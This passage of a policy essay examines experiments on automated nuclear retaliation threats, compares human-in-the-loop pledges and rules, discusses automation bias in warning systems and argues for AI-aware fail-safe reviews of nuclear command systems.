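| Sample | Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to back down | Expected chance of accidental nuclear use |
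|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Up 12.3 percentage points | Higher | Up more than 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant change | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant change | Higher | No significant change |

In the first study, 20 percent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed using missiles or aircraft to defend Estonia, compared with 10.9 percent of the others. The difference may have been larger because the automated version stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later studies. In the second study, automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

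The MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions, but automation made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing Putin's red line, or roughly ten of the 117. This is odd because automation was supposed to work by making the threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with a computer, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The study did not test either explanation.

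The MPs responded more to Putin's mention of nuclear weapons than to automation of the threat. After reading a vaguer threat, they put the chance of nuclear use at 34 percent. An explicit nuclear threat raised that estimate by about 4 points, and automating it added only about half a point, which could easily be chance.

The experiment is good evidence that automation can sometimes change how people react to a written threat, but it cannot show what a government would do in a crisis. The participants had no allies to consult, no military advice and no lives at stake. They also read that intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on, but a real government would have to decide whether to believe that. The experiment also concerned a state that uses automation to protect its conquest of a neighbour, whereas Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation to deter an attack on the United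 States.

Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch systems. They found that the public also thought the automated system was more likely to fire by mistake. This suggests a bad incentive, because a state that wanted to frighten its opponents might gain from a system that looked unreliable.

### What the rules say about failure and silence

Governments have mostly responded to this danger by promising to keep a "human in the loop". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* explains that a weapon with a human in the loop needs a person to select and authorize its targets. With a human "on the loop", a person can intervene, but the weapon does not need approval to act. If the operator does not respond, a weapon with a human in the loop therefore does nothing by default, while one with a human on the loop continues to act.

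Few of the rules say so directly.

| Rule | What it requires | What it says about failure or silence |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing |
| Trump–Xi talks, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions made with AI, by the American account | No written text |
| US defense act for fiscal year 2025, section 1638 | "Positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions | Implies no launch without a human action |
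| US report on nuclear policy, May 2026 | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions | Implies the same, but gives no rule for failed sensors |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Limits on weapons that can select or attack targets by themselves | A semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact must not choose new targets |

The 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping is so broad that it might even permit Lowther and McGiffin's system. A president who had approved the responses in advance could argue that a human had made the decision. The statement does not specify when the person must decide or what they must know at the time.

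The 2026 talks between Donald Trump and Xi added little that anyone can check. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included this. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the United States had earlier announced a channel for AI incidents, after a summit in September. This channel may be more useful when something goes wrong, because a government that received a strange warning could use it to ask about the warning, though this would help only if the other side answered.

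Section 1638 is harder to reconcile with automatic retaliation, because it requires human actions both when the president makes the decision and when it is carried out. But it is a statement of policy, under which the use of AI "should not compromise" this principle. It also presupposes a presidential decision. If the president is dead, other rules determine who can give an order.

The May 2026 report also covers the information that reaches the president. On a strict reading, it would require a person between an AI warning model and the president, as well as between the president and the missiles. It does not specify what the person between the model and the president should do if the model reports nothing because its radar has failed.

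The Pentagon directive is the only one of the five with an explicit rule for lost communications. The rule covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. Designers must ensure that such a weapon does not select and attack new targets on its own if it loses contact. It may still attack a target that an operator has already chosen, much as a bomber past its turn-back point could continue if its radio failed. The rule is therefore fail-safe only for new targets. It does not settle who may order a nuclear launch when the president is silent, and it would do little to stop a plan whose targets a president had approved years earlier.

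Other nuclear states have made similar promises in different words. Schwartz and Horowitz wrote that Russia, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, had made no such public commitment. But Russia said in its report to the 2026 review conference of the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty that human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in its nuclear forces. It has opposed using the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that it has no clear legal definition. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) also finds little clarity about what states mean by such terms. India and Pakistan have endorsed human control too. The Arms Control Association lists no pledge from North Korea, whose 2022 law calls for automatic retaliation.

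Even a precise agreement would be hard to enforce. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that limits on AI in nuclear systems are unlikely because verification would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a system that waits for an officer's approval could look the same as one that does not. The difference might be a single software setting, which a government could change after the inspectors leave.

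### A person who sees only what the machine reports

There is a good argument that human control is a sufficient safeguard. If a launch always requires a person to act, a software fault cannot cause one by itself. Officers can also use knowledge that the machine lacks, as Petrov did when he doubted that a real American attack would involve only a few missiles.

The objection is that this person may know only what the machine reports. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI throughout the command system may create false confidence in the information leaders see. Keating (2026) makes a similar point in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* and cites a CNN report about a recent U.S. military incident during the war with Iran.

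In an experiment Field describes, pilots told researchers they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator they trusted it anyway, and afterwards they said they had seen other evidence when there had been none. If people can remember confirmation that never existed, a rule requiring officers to confirm a warning may not be enough.

The value of human approval therefore depends on what else the person can see. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning system produces one convincing false alarm every ten years. An officer with separate instruments might wrongly accept one in 1,000 of these alarms, or one every 10,000 years, while an officer who sees only the model's conclusion might accept one in ten, or one every 100 years. Both systems would have a human in the loop and would satisfy the pledges.

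Requiring an officer's approval also does not prevent a missed attack, because the officer has nothing to approve when the model reports no attack. A model that reports no attack whenever its sensors fail could comply with every rule in the table.

The objection is right, and it is a reason to regulate the warning system as well as keep human approval, which still blocks one route to an accidental war. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* suggests that AI is less risky where little is at stake, people have time to review the output, its quality is easy to judge, and operators can isolate the system if it fails. Sorting old satellite photographs might meet these conditions, but warning a president who has six minutes to respond to incoming missiles would fail at least the first two.

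### Fail-safe reviews

Governments need to find out which parts of a nuclear system already depend on AI and what happens when those parts fail. They can do this through fail-safe reviews, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative defines as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use.

The US Congress commissioned a review of this kind in December 2021. According to the government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it covered the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, of the command and communications network, and of the systems that detect and assess an attack. Including warning systems is important because a fault in one can lead to the use of a weapon that is working perfectly. Including reliability also covers the requirement that weapons always work when their use is authorized, which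 a review of only accidental or unauthorized use could miss.

In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for new reviews, designed with AI in mind, in every country with nuclear weapons. It argued that debates about launch authority overlook AI in intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, all of which can shape what leaders believe in a crisis. Earlier reviewers could assume that a system behaved largely as designed and that human judgment was central to decisions, but the organization thought both assumptions might no longer hold. It added that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI, so a review team would need both kinds of expert.

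Reviewers could begin by disconnecting a sensor, as in the test described earlier, and tracing the result from the model to the duty officer's screen and the launch rules. If the screen shows an all-clear at any point, they have found a dangerous default. They would probably have to keep the finding secret, since an enemy could use it to choose which sensor to attack first. Other governments would then have to trust that someone had fixed the problem.
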